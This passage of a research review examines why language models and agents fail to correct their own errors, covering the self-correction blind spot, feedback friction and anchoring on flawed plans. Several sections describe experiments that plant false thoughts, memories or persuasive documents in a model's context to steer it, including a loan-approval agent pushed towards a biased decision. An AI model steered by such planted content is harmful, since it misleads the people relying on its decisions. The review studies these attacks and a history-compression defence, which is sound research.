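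It is less certain what the direction represents. Unlike an error in the model's own reply, an error in the user's message appears to have a different author, and the model is about to start a new turn rather than partway through one it may be about to finish. Tsui's design always changes apparent authorship and turn position together, because the same header names the speaker and opens the turn. Tsui therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. Turn position may matter, since under strong steering Llama sometimes printed the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it had just received a message to answer.

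Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating a failure to see errors from a failure to act on them. They planted a wrong intermediate result in a model's thoughts, added a second copy of it, and ended with a request to audit the reasoning and name any error, so the model always started a new turn. Only the label on the second copy varied. When the copy was presented as another of the model's own thoughts, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the error in 23.3 per cent of 30 mathematics problems. When it was presented as a "memory" in a system message, the model did so in 70.0 per cent. At least one external label significantly raised the rejection rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

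The wording of the label seems to matter as much as the role. When Chen and colleagues replaced "memory" with a nonsense word but kept the system message, the rate was 30.0 per cent, barely higher than for a copy in the model's thoughts. With a plain user message, it was 43.3 per cent.

The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Qwen's final answer was correct in 76.7 per cent of cases when the model was given only the original thought, and in 80.0 per cent with the memory label. In Llama-3.3-70B, the label raised explicit rejections from 0 to 86.7 per cent while correct answers fell from 70.0 to 56.7 per cent, a drop that could be chance in so small a sample. The label changed whether the models mentioned the error, which is useful if a person needs to find out about it, but had no clear effect on whether their final answers were correct. Judging a revision by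 what the model writes about its mistakes could therefore make anchoring look much worse than it is.

In one further test, answers did differ greatly with the label. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a false result planted in its own thoughts 83.3 per cent of the time, but at most 3.3 per cent of the time when the result came from a user, a tool or a memory. The prompts differed from those in the audit test, which may explain why the planted thoughts did so much more damage here. Adding just one sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true raised adoption from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

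Some models have an internal signal that distinguishes messages labelled as their own from other messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented the same text in the same position as a message from the assistant, the user or the system. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal states for the assistant's version differed from those for the other two. Seven models could also identify which messages were theirs, and editing the signal removed this ability in every case tested. The study did not test error correction, so it does not connect the signal to the blind spot. A good test would be to check whether the 12 models without the signal also have the blind spot. If they do, the signal cannot be its cause.

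If the label matters, moving a draft into a fresh session should help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a fresh session removes the trigger for the blind spot, but it did not measure the blind spot.

### Errors that models make themselves

Planted errors mostly fall on problems that the model can solve, whereas a model's own errors cluster on problems that it can't. The 64.5 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of real errors that models could fix if the errors were presented to them differently.

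Tsui checked this by collecting errors that three small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected, then presenting them as the user's errors. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the collection contains only errors the models left uncorrected, so the rate for the model's own reply is zero and any success at all would give a blind spot of 100 per cent. When Tsui left out two sources of very hard mathematics problems, the rates on the remaining problems in that collection were 10.5 to 12.5 per cent.

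Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2 per cent of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC when they were in the user's message, but 4.3 per cent of its own mathematical errors in one collection and 9.9 per cent in another.

Tsui treats the natural-error figures as a lower bound on how many errors a model had the knowledge to catch, but they may slightly overstate that number. A model shown its error in a user's message gets a new attempt at the problem, and some new attempts would succeed even if the model did not detect the error. Giving the model only the question again would have measured how often that happens.

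Changing the apparent author did not fix the other 89 to 96 per cent of errors, and the reasons are harder to determine. The models probably lacked the knowledge to fix many of them, and anchoring cannot explain those errors. But a model can also fail to examine a user's solution carefully.

The balance could differ in stronger models. Li proposes in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) that stronger models make deeper errors than weaker ones. If so, changing the label would help them even less.

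### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way errors spread through a model's internal states. They treat writing as a chain of states, one for each token, in which each state is the previous one plus an update. An error is a small disturbance to an early state. For every step there is a matrix J that gives the effect of a small change in one state on the next, and the product of these matrices gives the effect over a text of T tokens:

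F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Applying F repeatedly makes any disturbance die away if ρ is below 1, but makes some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu assume that the J matrices have a limited size, that the states follow this additive form, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. Their main theorem is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1.

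The argument is that a growing error makes the model at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one, so the model cannot detect the error. An error in the user's message is said not to grow this way because it enters as a fixed token, but all text in the context consists of fixed tokens, whoever wrote it. In Tsui's experiment, the model had generated neither version of the error, so the two versions did not differ in the way the proof requires. The proof also needs a reason why a growing error would be undetectable, since a larger error might be easier to notice.

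A second theorem concerns correction words. It gives each one a sensitivity κ, the size of its effect on the state relative to the total, and says that the word triggers correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so practically any word would pass the threshold. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge this, but their first theorem allows a blind spot only in this range. They check the threshold against "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their estimate of 0.243 for the word. At that value of ρ, however, the model should have no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. Another problem is that the proof derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above.

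Petrova and Vejsiu report a test of the theory's prediction. They estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary language models, with blind spots of 64.2 and 61.5 per cent, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, with blind spots of 9.8 and 7.4 per cent. As predicted, ρ was above 1 in the ordinary models and below 1 in the reasoning models. But the two kinds of model differ in many ways, and any other quantity that happened to be higher in ordinary models would show the same pattern. Changing ρ within one model and measuring the blind spot again would be a much stronger test.

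Their numbers also raise doubts. They report that the predictions match the measured rates to within 3.2 per cent, but the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size, so the 3.2 per cent shows only how closely a line fitted to the data matches it. Their main results give the four models' blind spot before any intervention as 64.5 per cent, but the four rates they list average 35.7 per cent, and 64.5 is Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models. The spectral account is best read as a conjecture with a flawed derivation.

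### Errors that justify earlier errors

An older idea is that a model invents false support for a mistake because it has already committed itself to an answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, American senators and connecting flights. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before doing the working the questions required, and then explained the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it correctly said no.

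ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false explanations in this way, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. These rates are far above the 4 to 11 per cent in Tsui's natural-error test, but the task was much easier. Zhang and colleagues picked out the false claim and asked about it alone, while Tsui's models had to find the error in a whole answer and then solve the problem. The claim was also always false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised the score.

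Telling the models to think step by step made them far more accurate, which supports the idea that answering too early causes many of the errors. About 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a claim that it could recognise as false in a new session. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make such claims because training rewards text that is consistent with what came before, but they did not test this explanation. The new session removed the earlier answer, isolated the claim and changed the question, and any of these changes could have helped GPT-4 recognise the error.

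*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how strongly one fabrication predicts the next in long factual answers by open Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still fabricated less overall. After a supported claim, it fabricated the next one 29 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the smallest model. Some of the clustering may come from the subject matter, since a model that knows little about one part of a topic will tend to get several neighbouring claims wrong. Chakrabarti reduced this effect by looking only at answers that contained both kinds of claim, but a model's knowledge can still vary within an answer.

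Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing. Where a model's predictions differed sharply from a stronger model's, the method reduced the probability of words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent across six models. The improvement depended on the stronger model's knowledge, so it does not show that the weaker models recognised their errors and carried on regardless. One of Chakrabarti's measurements suggests that errors become harder to detect when they follow other errors. A common warning signal, which checks whether a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, was about 30 per cent weaker for fabrications that directly followed another than for the first in a run. An agent's context keeps growing, so an early error can influence many more later steps.

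The proposed causes with the best experimental support are how the conversation labels the text and the supply of correction traces in training. When researchers changed each of them, the models' corrections changed too, though mainly for planted errors. It is plausible but untested that models defend an early mistake to stay consistent, and the spectral account has even less support. For the errors that small models make on their own, not knowing the right answer is probably a bigger obstacle than any of these.

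## Does correct feedback from outside dislodge a flawed draft?

Correct feedback usually dislodges a flawed draft if it specifies what to change. Telling the model only that it is wrong helps less, and some wrong answers remain after ten rounds of accurate hints. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can improve their answers when feedback is reliable, and concluded that the bottleneck was producing such feedback. A later experiment largely removed that bottleneck to test what limits remained.

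### Ten rounds of hints

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, had one model solve problems while another, GPT-4.1 mini, commented on its mistakes. The commenting model received the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for five of the nine tasks, a full worked solution. It had to point out the faulty step or explain how to reach the answer without revealing the answer itself, and software masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again with its earlier attempts and all the feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

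The solvers were three Llama models, each with at least 70 billion total parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The tasks covered mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice exams, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and five-digit multiplication. For each task, Jiang and colleagues set a target equal to the accuracy an ideal solver would reach by using all the feedback. The target was lower where the feedback was faulty.

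Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target for every model. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short on the 30 contest problems of AIME 2024, and they finished 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model exceeded 20 per cent accuracy when it had to treat the numbers as base 16.

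OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems Claude had failed to solve. It attributed the failure to the solver not following good feedback in all of the AIME cases, 86 to 100 per cent of those on GPQA, 72 per cent on trivia, and 63 to 65 per cent on MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Bad feedback accounted for most of the rest. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with 96 per cent of the labels.

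These labels do not show why the solver failed to follow the feedback. A model may understand a correct hint about a contest problem and still be unable to carry out the step it describes. Some of the feedback also gave the solver little to follow. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was to work out which crop had come first, but it included no fact that would identify the crop, and Scout chose wheat again.

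Scout could still have ruled wheat out, so the multiple-choice results are better evidence of resistance. No question had more than ten options and the solver had eleven attempts, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would have solved every question, whatever it knew. Instead, models often kept returning to one or two options. When the only feedback was that the answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick finished with about 86 per cent accuracy on GPQA, where each question has four options.

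Repeating an answer that the feedback has ruled out fits the definition of anchoring, but the draft may not be the cause. A model that strongly associates wheat with the question might choose it again even with an empty context. The experiment had no condition that kept the hints but hid the earlier attempts, so it can't rule this out.

### What the resistance depends on

Jiang and colleagues ruled out three explanations. The first was the length of the reasoning a problem requires, but Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The second was familiarity, but Llama 3.3's gains on trivia were not consistently related to how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages. The third was that some questions are too hard for every model, but all three Llama models failed on only 36 per cent of the AIME problems that at least one of them got wrong, and on six other tasks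 the overlap was 20 per cent or less.

In an early version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the answer and found no link to improvement. In the published version, they used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They found that confident answers, those the model gives with much the same meaning each time it is asked, were harder to correct. This makes it more plausible that the model's underlying belief, and not seeing its draft, keeps it from changing some of these answers.

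In more than 95 per cent of cases, the models' responses expressed understanding of the feedback and willingness to change, but the models often failed to apply it.

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. They first raised the temperature slightly each round, making the model's choice of tokens more random. The answers became more varied but hardly more accurate. They then had the model produce 25 answers per round, discarded any it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. If none were left, they picked from all 25.

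The second remedy is a prohibition imposed after the draft, but software enforced it, so it did not depend on the model's obedience. It raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but not to the target. A multiple-choice question could stay unsolved under this rule only if, in some rounds, none of the 25 samples contained a usable new option. The rule is weaker on open questions because ruling out one wrong number leaves countless others.

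### A verdict, a location or an instruction

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared feedback that a draft is wrong, feedback on where the problem is, and feedback on how to fix it. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a vital detail, substituting a wrong name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. It also wrote short comments like those a hurried user might type.

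Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers with and without a comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each fault was gone. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 per cent of the faults when the comment explained the fix and 86.3 per cent when there was no comment. Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9 per cent with such a comment and 42.7 per cent without one according to the paper's text, or 80.8 and 49.2 per cent according to its tables. The table below uses the figures from the paper's tables. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

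| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash: faults fixed | Qwen3-8B: faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Feedback from real conversations also helped, raising the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable because the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's, though they agreed strongly on the planted faults.

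The high repair rates are compatible with the resistance that Jiang and colleagues found. The planted faults were small, so the right revision stayed close to the draft, and the most detailed comments stated the correction. The revising models also hadn't written the drafts. The experiment shows that models can make a local repair when told how, but it doesn't show that feedback can get them to abandon a draft whose whole approach is wrong.

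Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem only when given feedback, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the revision made with feedback or the one made without it was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the repaired revision in 54.6 per cent of the cases with planted faults and 34 per cent of those from real conversations. A self-refinement loop that lets a model choose between revisions could therefore discard the one that used the feedback correctly.

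### Is the content doing the work?

A model that receives feedback also gets another attempt, which may succeed whatever the feedback contains. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of retrying, using 50 sliding-tile puzzles that models had to solve without running code. After a failure, a model had up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position it had reached. In the control condition, the prompt presented this position as a new puzzle. In the other conditions, the prompt either named the error or named it and also gave the length of the shortest solution.

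GPT-5-Thinking rose from 30 to 68 per cent with the fullest feedback and its best prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini never exceeded 18 per cent, which both reached in the control condition, without feedback. When the prompt contained worked step-by-step examples, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

The design also forced models to build on the start of their failed attempt, however poor it was. GPT-5-Thinking's successful solutions averaged 49 moves on puzzles that needed 21. Restarting from the original position might have produced shorter solutions, but Schepanowski and Ling did not test that.

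Another useful control is feedback that doesn't fit the error. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students who held a particular misconception. They dropped it about as often when the feedback addressed a different misconception as when it addressed theirs, because any feedback led them to solve the problem from scratch. A role-played mistake is probably easier to drop than a real one, but a better answer after feedback still doesn't prove that the model used its content.

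### Turning violations into instructions

Planning problems allow precise feedback because a program can simulate a plan and find the action that breaks a rule. An agent's tools can return similar evidence, but usually without explaining what it means for the plan. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that checks a plan's format, tests whether each action is possible and infers which goal the plan seems to pursue. It turns any violation into a plain-language instruction. The model then revised its plan for up to five rounds.

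The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Mystery is a version of Blocksworld that replaces meaningful terms such as "pick-up" with arbitrary symbols.

| Model | Blocksworld: alone | Blocksworld: with verifier | Mystery: alone | Mystery: with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 65.5 |

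Some of the improvement on Blocksworld came from describing the rules in plain language before the model wrote its first plan. In a separate breakdown, which started from higher scores, the feedback itself added 14.5 points for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, half or less of their gains in the main experiment. The verifier also ended the loop once a plan worked, so extra attempts would have raised the scores even without any instructions.

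GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 barely improved on Mystery, although the verifier could check those plans just as precisely. Neither model had solved any of these problems unaided, so lack of ability explains their failures better than anchoring on a draft does.

Accurate feedback could also make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues let the loop continue past the first working plan to look for the shortest one, the share of problems that ended with a working plan fell from 71.3 to 63.2 per cent.

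### Corrections that arrive before the draft

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used a verifier to find errors in a model's plans for practice problems, then added the corrections to the prompt for all later problems. The method focuses on the first impossible action in each plan, because everything after it depends on a situation that could not arise. Each correction is a single example of the right output for that step, such as the directions a robot can move from one square of a grid.

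After 60 practice problems on a grid of 64 squares, 89 per cent of DeepSeek V3's plans for new problems contained no illegal moves. The best alternative, a majority vote over five attempts, reached 59 per cent, and Self-Refine reached 51. Feedback during the attempt helped much less. When the verifier checked each move a ReAct agent proposed, the share of valid plans rose from 48 to 55 per cent, and in a larger maze the share stayed at 6 per cent.

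This comparison favours giving corrections before the draft, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The method drew on corrections from 60 problems, which together may have given the model a partial map of the grid. Its prompt format also differed from ReAct's, and the corrections were positive examples of what the model could do rather than negative constraints.

The accuracy of the corrections also mattered. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner in the maze, 57 per cent of plans were valid when all the corrections were right, and 36 per cent were valid when Kumar and Cohen had corrupted half of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections in place of the verifier, 35 per cent of plans were valid.

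### How much of the failure is resistance?

When a model is told only that its answer is wrong, much of its apparent resistance to correction comes from a lack of information. Llama 4 Maverick solved about 47 per cent of the AIME problems with this bare verdict and 73 per cent with the hints. The hints therefore removed about half of the remaining failures on AIME, and they removed about three-quarters on GPQA. In the user-feedback experiment, explaining the fix removed slightly more than half of the faults that remained after a bare verdict, for both the large and the small model.

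Some of the remaining failures reflect a lack of ability, as on Mystery, and others reflect resistance to feedback, as when a model repeats a rejected option. No experiment has measured how many fall into each group.

The share of failures that researchers attribute to resistance also depends on how good the feedback was. Madaan and colleagues traced nearly all the failed refinements they examined to the model's own feedback. Jiang and colleagues attributed most of the failures they examined to the solver, but they had supplied nearly perfect feedback, and the solver had already fixed the easier errors in earlier rounds. Resistance limits how much a model gains from good feedback, but in ordinary self-refinement, where the model has to find its own faults, bad feedback is probably the more common cause of failure.

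## How does a flawed first plan survive an agent's later rounds?

A flawed first plan survives mainly because the agent keeps rereading its own support for the plan and often fails to collect evidence against it. If the first round of feedback doesn't correct the plan, later rounds usually don't either. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers planted the bias, so it is a better guide to how a flawed plan persists than to how often mistakes the agent makes on its own persist.

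### Three rounds of feedback

*Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed biased plans from round to round. Its agents made 112 decisions in 16 fields, such as whether a bank should approve a loan. Each agent read a document from an outside party, made a plan, called a tool, read the result and revised the plan, repeating this cycle until it reached a decision. The researchers planted content in the document that favoured one outcome, but the tools always held enough evidence against that outcome. In one task, a freelancer with a debt ratio of 55 per cent applies for a loan, and the agent can learn from a policy tool that the bank does not directly approve anyone above 50 per cent.

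All the agents used GPT-5.1, but they received feedback in four ways. A plain ReAct agent had only the tool results, and the others added a critique (Self-Refine), a written reflection (Reflexion) or information from independent sources (CRITIC).

On average, the first round corrected 46.0 per cent of the biased plans. The second corrected 12.8 per cent of those that remained, and the third 7.1 per cent of those still left. Multiplying the survival rates gives

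0.540 × 0.872 × 0.929 ≈ 0.44

which matches the 43.5 per cent of final decisions that followed the bias. The match suggests that few plans changed after the third round and that few corrected plans relapsed. Out of 100 biased plans, the first round corrected 46, the second about seven and the third about three. Zang and colleagues call this pattern an "initialization anchoring weakness". The third-round rate is the least certain, because an automatic evaluator labelled the runs, and in a separate check it disagreed with people on 4 to 11 per cent of outputs.

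### Weaker rounds or harder cases?

Correction rates could also fall because of survivor bias. If the first round corrects the easy cases, later rounds receive mostly hard ones and will correct fewer of them, even if the feedback is just as good.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that makes more errors once a failed attempt is in its context. One company's coding agent solved 76.1 per cent of problems in one attempt and 81.2 per cent in three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6 per cent. Yang concludes that the failed attempts made each later step 7.1 times as likely to go wrong. But the model adjusts one unknown value to match one published figure, so a close fit was guaranteed. Another agent in the same paper retried with no failed attempts in its context and still solved only 49.5 per cent of problems in five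 attempts, compared with a predicted 86.7 per cent. The likely reason is that some problems were much harder than others.

Zang and colleagues addressed survivor bias by intervening in one round at a time. In one test they blocked correction, keeping the biased recommendation in place regardless of the feedback. Blocking correction in the first round raised the share of biased final decisions by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the second round and 3.8 for the third. This ordering is weak evidence on its own, because blocking whichever round corrects the most plans should raise the share the most.

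The size of the first effect is more informative. When the first round was blocked, the 46 plans in every 100 that it would have corrected went on to the later rounds. If the other 54 behaved as before, the later rounds corrected only about 16 of those 46. If survivor bias were the only cause, the later rounds should have corrected most of the 46, because these were the easy cases.

This test may exaggerate how weak the later rounds are. A blocked plan stays in the history as a recommendation that appears to have withstood criticism, which could make it more convincing. Blocking the second round added 9.0 points, even though that round normally corrects only about seven plans in 100, so the block seems to have both prevented corrections and strengthened the bias.

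In the opposite test, the researchers replaced the biased plan with a corrected one. Doing this in the first round lowered the share of biased final decisions by 13.7 percentage points, and doing it later had a smaller effect. The plans that survived the first round were probably harder cases, so survivor bias explains part of this decline. About 30 per cent of decisions still followed the bias, although almost none should have if the corrected plans had stayed corrected. The bias most likely returned because the agent could still read the planted document.

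The researchers also varied when the planted content arrived, while keeping the number of feedback rounds after it the same. The share of biased decisions was 43.5 per cent when the content arrived before planning, and 38.7, 34.4 and 29.9 per cent when it arrived after one, two and three rounds. This decline fits anchoring, because late content had to overturn an existing sound plan. However, by then the agent had also gathered evidence from its tools, which could have had the same effect. Even when the content arrived after three rounds, the share of biased decisions was more than two-thirds of what it was when the content arrived before planning, so early arrival made bias more common but was not necessary for it.

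### What keeps the plan in place

An agent's history contains its earlier plans, feedback and tool results. With the full history, 43.5 per cent of final decisions followed the bias. When the agent could see only the task and the previous round, the figure fell to 30.7 per cent, even though this also hid some of the evidence it had collected. When the researchers kept the full history but replaced the passages that supported the bias with neutral text, the figure fell from 43.5 to 27.2 per cent. A long context cannot explain this drop, because the history kept its structure and only the supporting text changed. The agent's own earlier support for the plan therefore accounts for roughly 16 of the 43.5 points.

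In the clearest test of anchoring, Zang and colleagues wrote four versions of the initial plan for each task and kept the document, the first tool result and the form of feedback the same.

| Initial plan | Corrected in the first round | Final decisions that followed the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the bias | 89.5% | 6.0% |
| Neutral | 69.0% | 17.3% |
| Mildly biased | 44.2% | 45.1% |
| Strongly biased | 52.0% | 37.4% |

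A mildly biased plan led to 27.8 points more biased decisions than a neutral one. The plan added no evidence about the loan or the product, so this difference fits the definition of anchoring well. Mild bias lasted longest, probably because the plan still listed the right criteria and looked reasonable. A strongly biased plan largely ignored the opposing criteria, so it clashed more visibly with the task.

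A sound first plan also had a lasting effect. About 9 per cent of decisions went in the biased direction when the documents contained no planted content, but only 6.0 per cent did with planted content and an opposing first plan. The tendency that preserves a flawed plan can also protect a good one from misleading material.

The amount of opposing evidence mattered even more than the history. Decisions followed the bias 58.8 per cent of the time when the tools returned no opposing evidence, 43.5 per cent when the agent chose its own searches, as it normally would, and 18.3 per cent when it received all the relevant evidence. Much of the bias therefore survived because the agent never retrieved the facts that would have refuted it.

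It is less clear whether that failure to search is anchoring. A biased plan could steer the agent away from tools that would return contradictory evidence, but an agent with a neutral plan might miss the same evidence. Zang and colleagues did not compare the searches that followed different plans. The 18.3 per cent that remained with complete evidence is a better guide to how often agents keep a bias despite facts they can see, although some of those decisions would have been the same without any planted content.

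The consequence for security is that material written to survive the first check can steer an agent's final decision.

Zang and colleagues propose a defence that compresses the agent's history after every round. A second model rewrites the history as a record of completed actions, tool calls and returned evidence, leaving out recommendations, reasons and future plans. The agent then revises its plan without seeing which conclusions it had been leaning towards. In tests with more persistent planted material than before, compression cut the share of biased decisions from 82 to 35 per cent for the Reflexion agent and from 78 to 33 per cent for the ReAct agent. The Reflexion agent also corrected 46 per cent of its biased plans in the first round, up from 16 per cent. The researchers did not report how compression affects ordinary tasks, where an agent may need to remember why it made an earlier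 choice.

### Do honest mistakes last as long?

The correction rates for planted bias probably do not apply to honest mistakes. The planted documents were designed to persuade, and they stayed in the agent's context throughout. An honest mistake does not come from such a document, but it may come from a gap in the model's knowledge or a habit of reasoning, either of which would also persist. The agent in the experiment always had tools that could refute the bias, whereas an agent in real use may have no tool that can reveal its error. The effect of the agent's own earlier text is more likely to apply to honest mistakes, because it appeared when the document stayed the same and only the history or the initial plan changed.

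Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied mistakes that agents made on their own. They collected 2,518 runs by agents repairing software, operating a computer through a terminal and analysing biological data. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. People marked the first mistake in each run, judging it by what the agent could have known at the time. The agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5 per cent of the runs with such a mistake. In 38.5 per cent, it never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong.

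Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. In software repair, agents failed to identify the mistake through their own reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, but they still solved 72 per cent of the tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed it. When operating a computer, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. Without a visible error, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven. These results agree with the experiment on planted bias, where evidence from the tools helped more than the agent's own review.

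Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step, but 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. If each step depended only on the one before it, a cluster would last an average of 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 in computer use. An agent can therefore soon return to steps that look sensible without undoing the damage. In these two fields, 84.1 per cent of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

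The clusters do not prove that one mistake caused the next. A difficult part of a task can produce several mistakes in a row, and combining the runs of strong and weak models would also strengthen the pattern. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 per cent of failed runs, so not every failure begins with a decisive early error.

Studies of other agents also find that errors often start early, though not always. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), for research agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run, but an open-source agent made more of its errors late. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts anchoring as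 a separate type of error. Anchoring was less common than missing evidence, but runs that contained it were more likely to fail.

Settling on a plan early is not necessarily a mistake, since an agent that stops reconsidering may have found good evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had a Llama-3.1-70B agent answer each of 100 research questions ten times and compared the model's internal states across the runs. When the states were already similar at the fourth step, the runs tended to have similar lengths. Much of this link disappeared once they controlled for how similar the retrieved evidence was. Questions that the agent consistently got wrong looked much like those it got right. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy did not clearly change its accuracy, which was 90.8 per cent with the instruction and 92.3 per cent without it.

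### Errors that lead to new errors

An agent that does not defend its first mistake may still make more mistakes because the first is in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list that pairs words with numbers. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so only new errors lowered the score.

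Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, yet they too got worse as the errors increased. The earlier mistakes were no reason to add the next number incorrectly, but Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow errors with more errors.

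Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The experiments did not establish whether the models' training or the removal of earlier reasoning was responsible. For a model that did not reason first, showing only the most recent turns also helped, but that works only when the task does not depend on older information. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals did not solve the problem, because they sometimes made new errors while checking.

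The effect is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat itself because it cannot generate a better plan.

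In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) examined why agents repeat an action that has just failed. Gumaan gave six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) a tool call with a deliberate fault and measured how likely each model was to write that exact call before and after seeing it fail. When the choice was limited to four possible calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

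To find the cause, Gumaan compared a real error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. This splits the change in the log-probability of repeating the call into two parts:

total change = effect of having the call in the context + effect of marking it as failed

The first part accounted for 83 per cent of the total. Changing the wording of the error message made almost no difference, so the models seemed to copy the call because it was there. The larger models copied less, but the study does not show whether the effect disappears in models hundreds of times their size.

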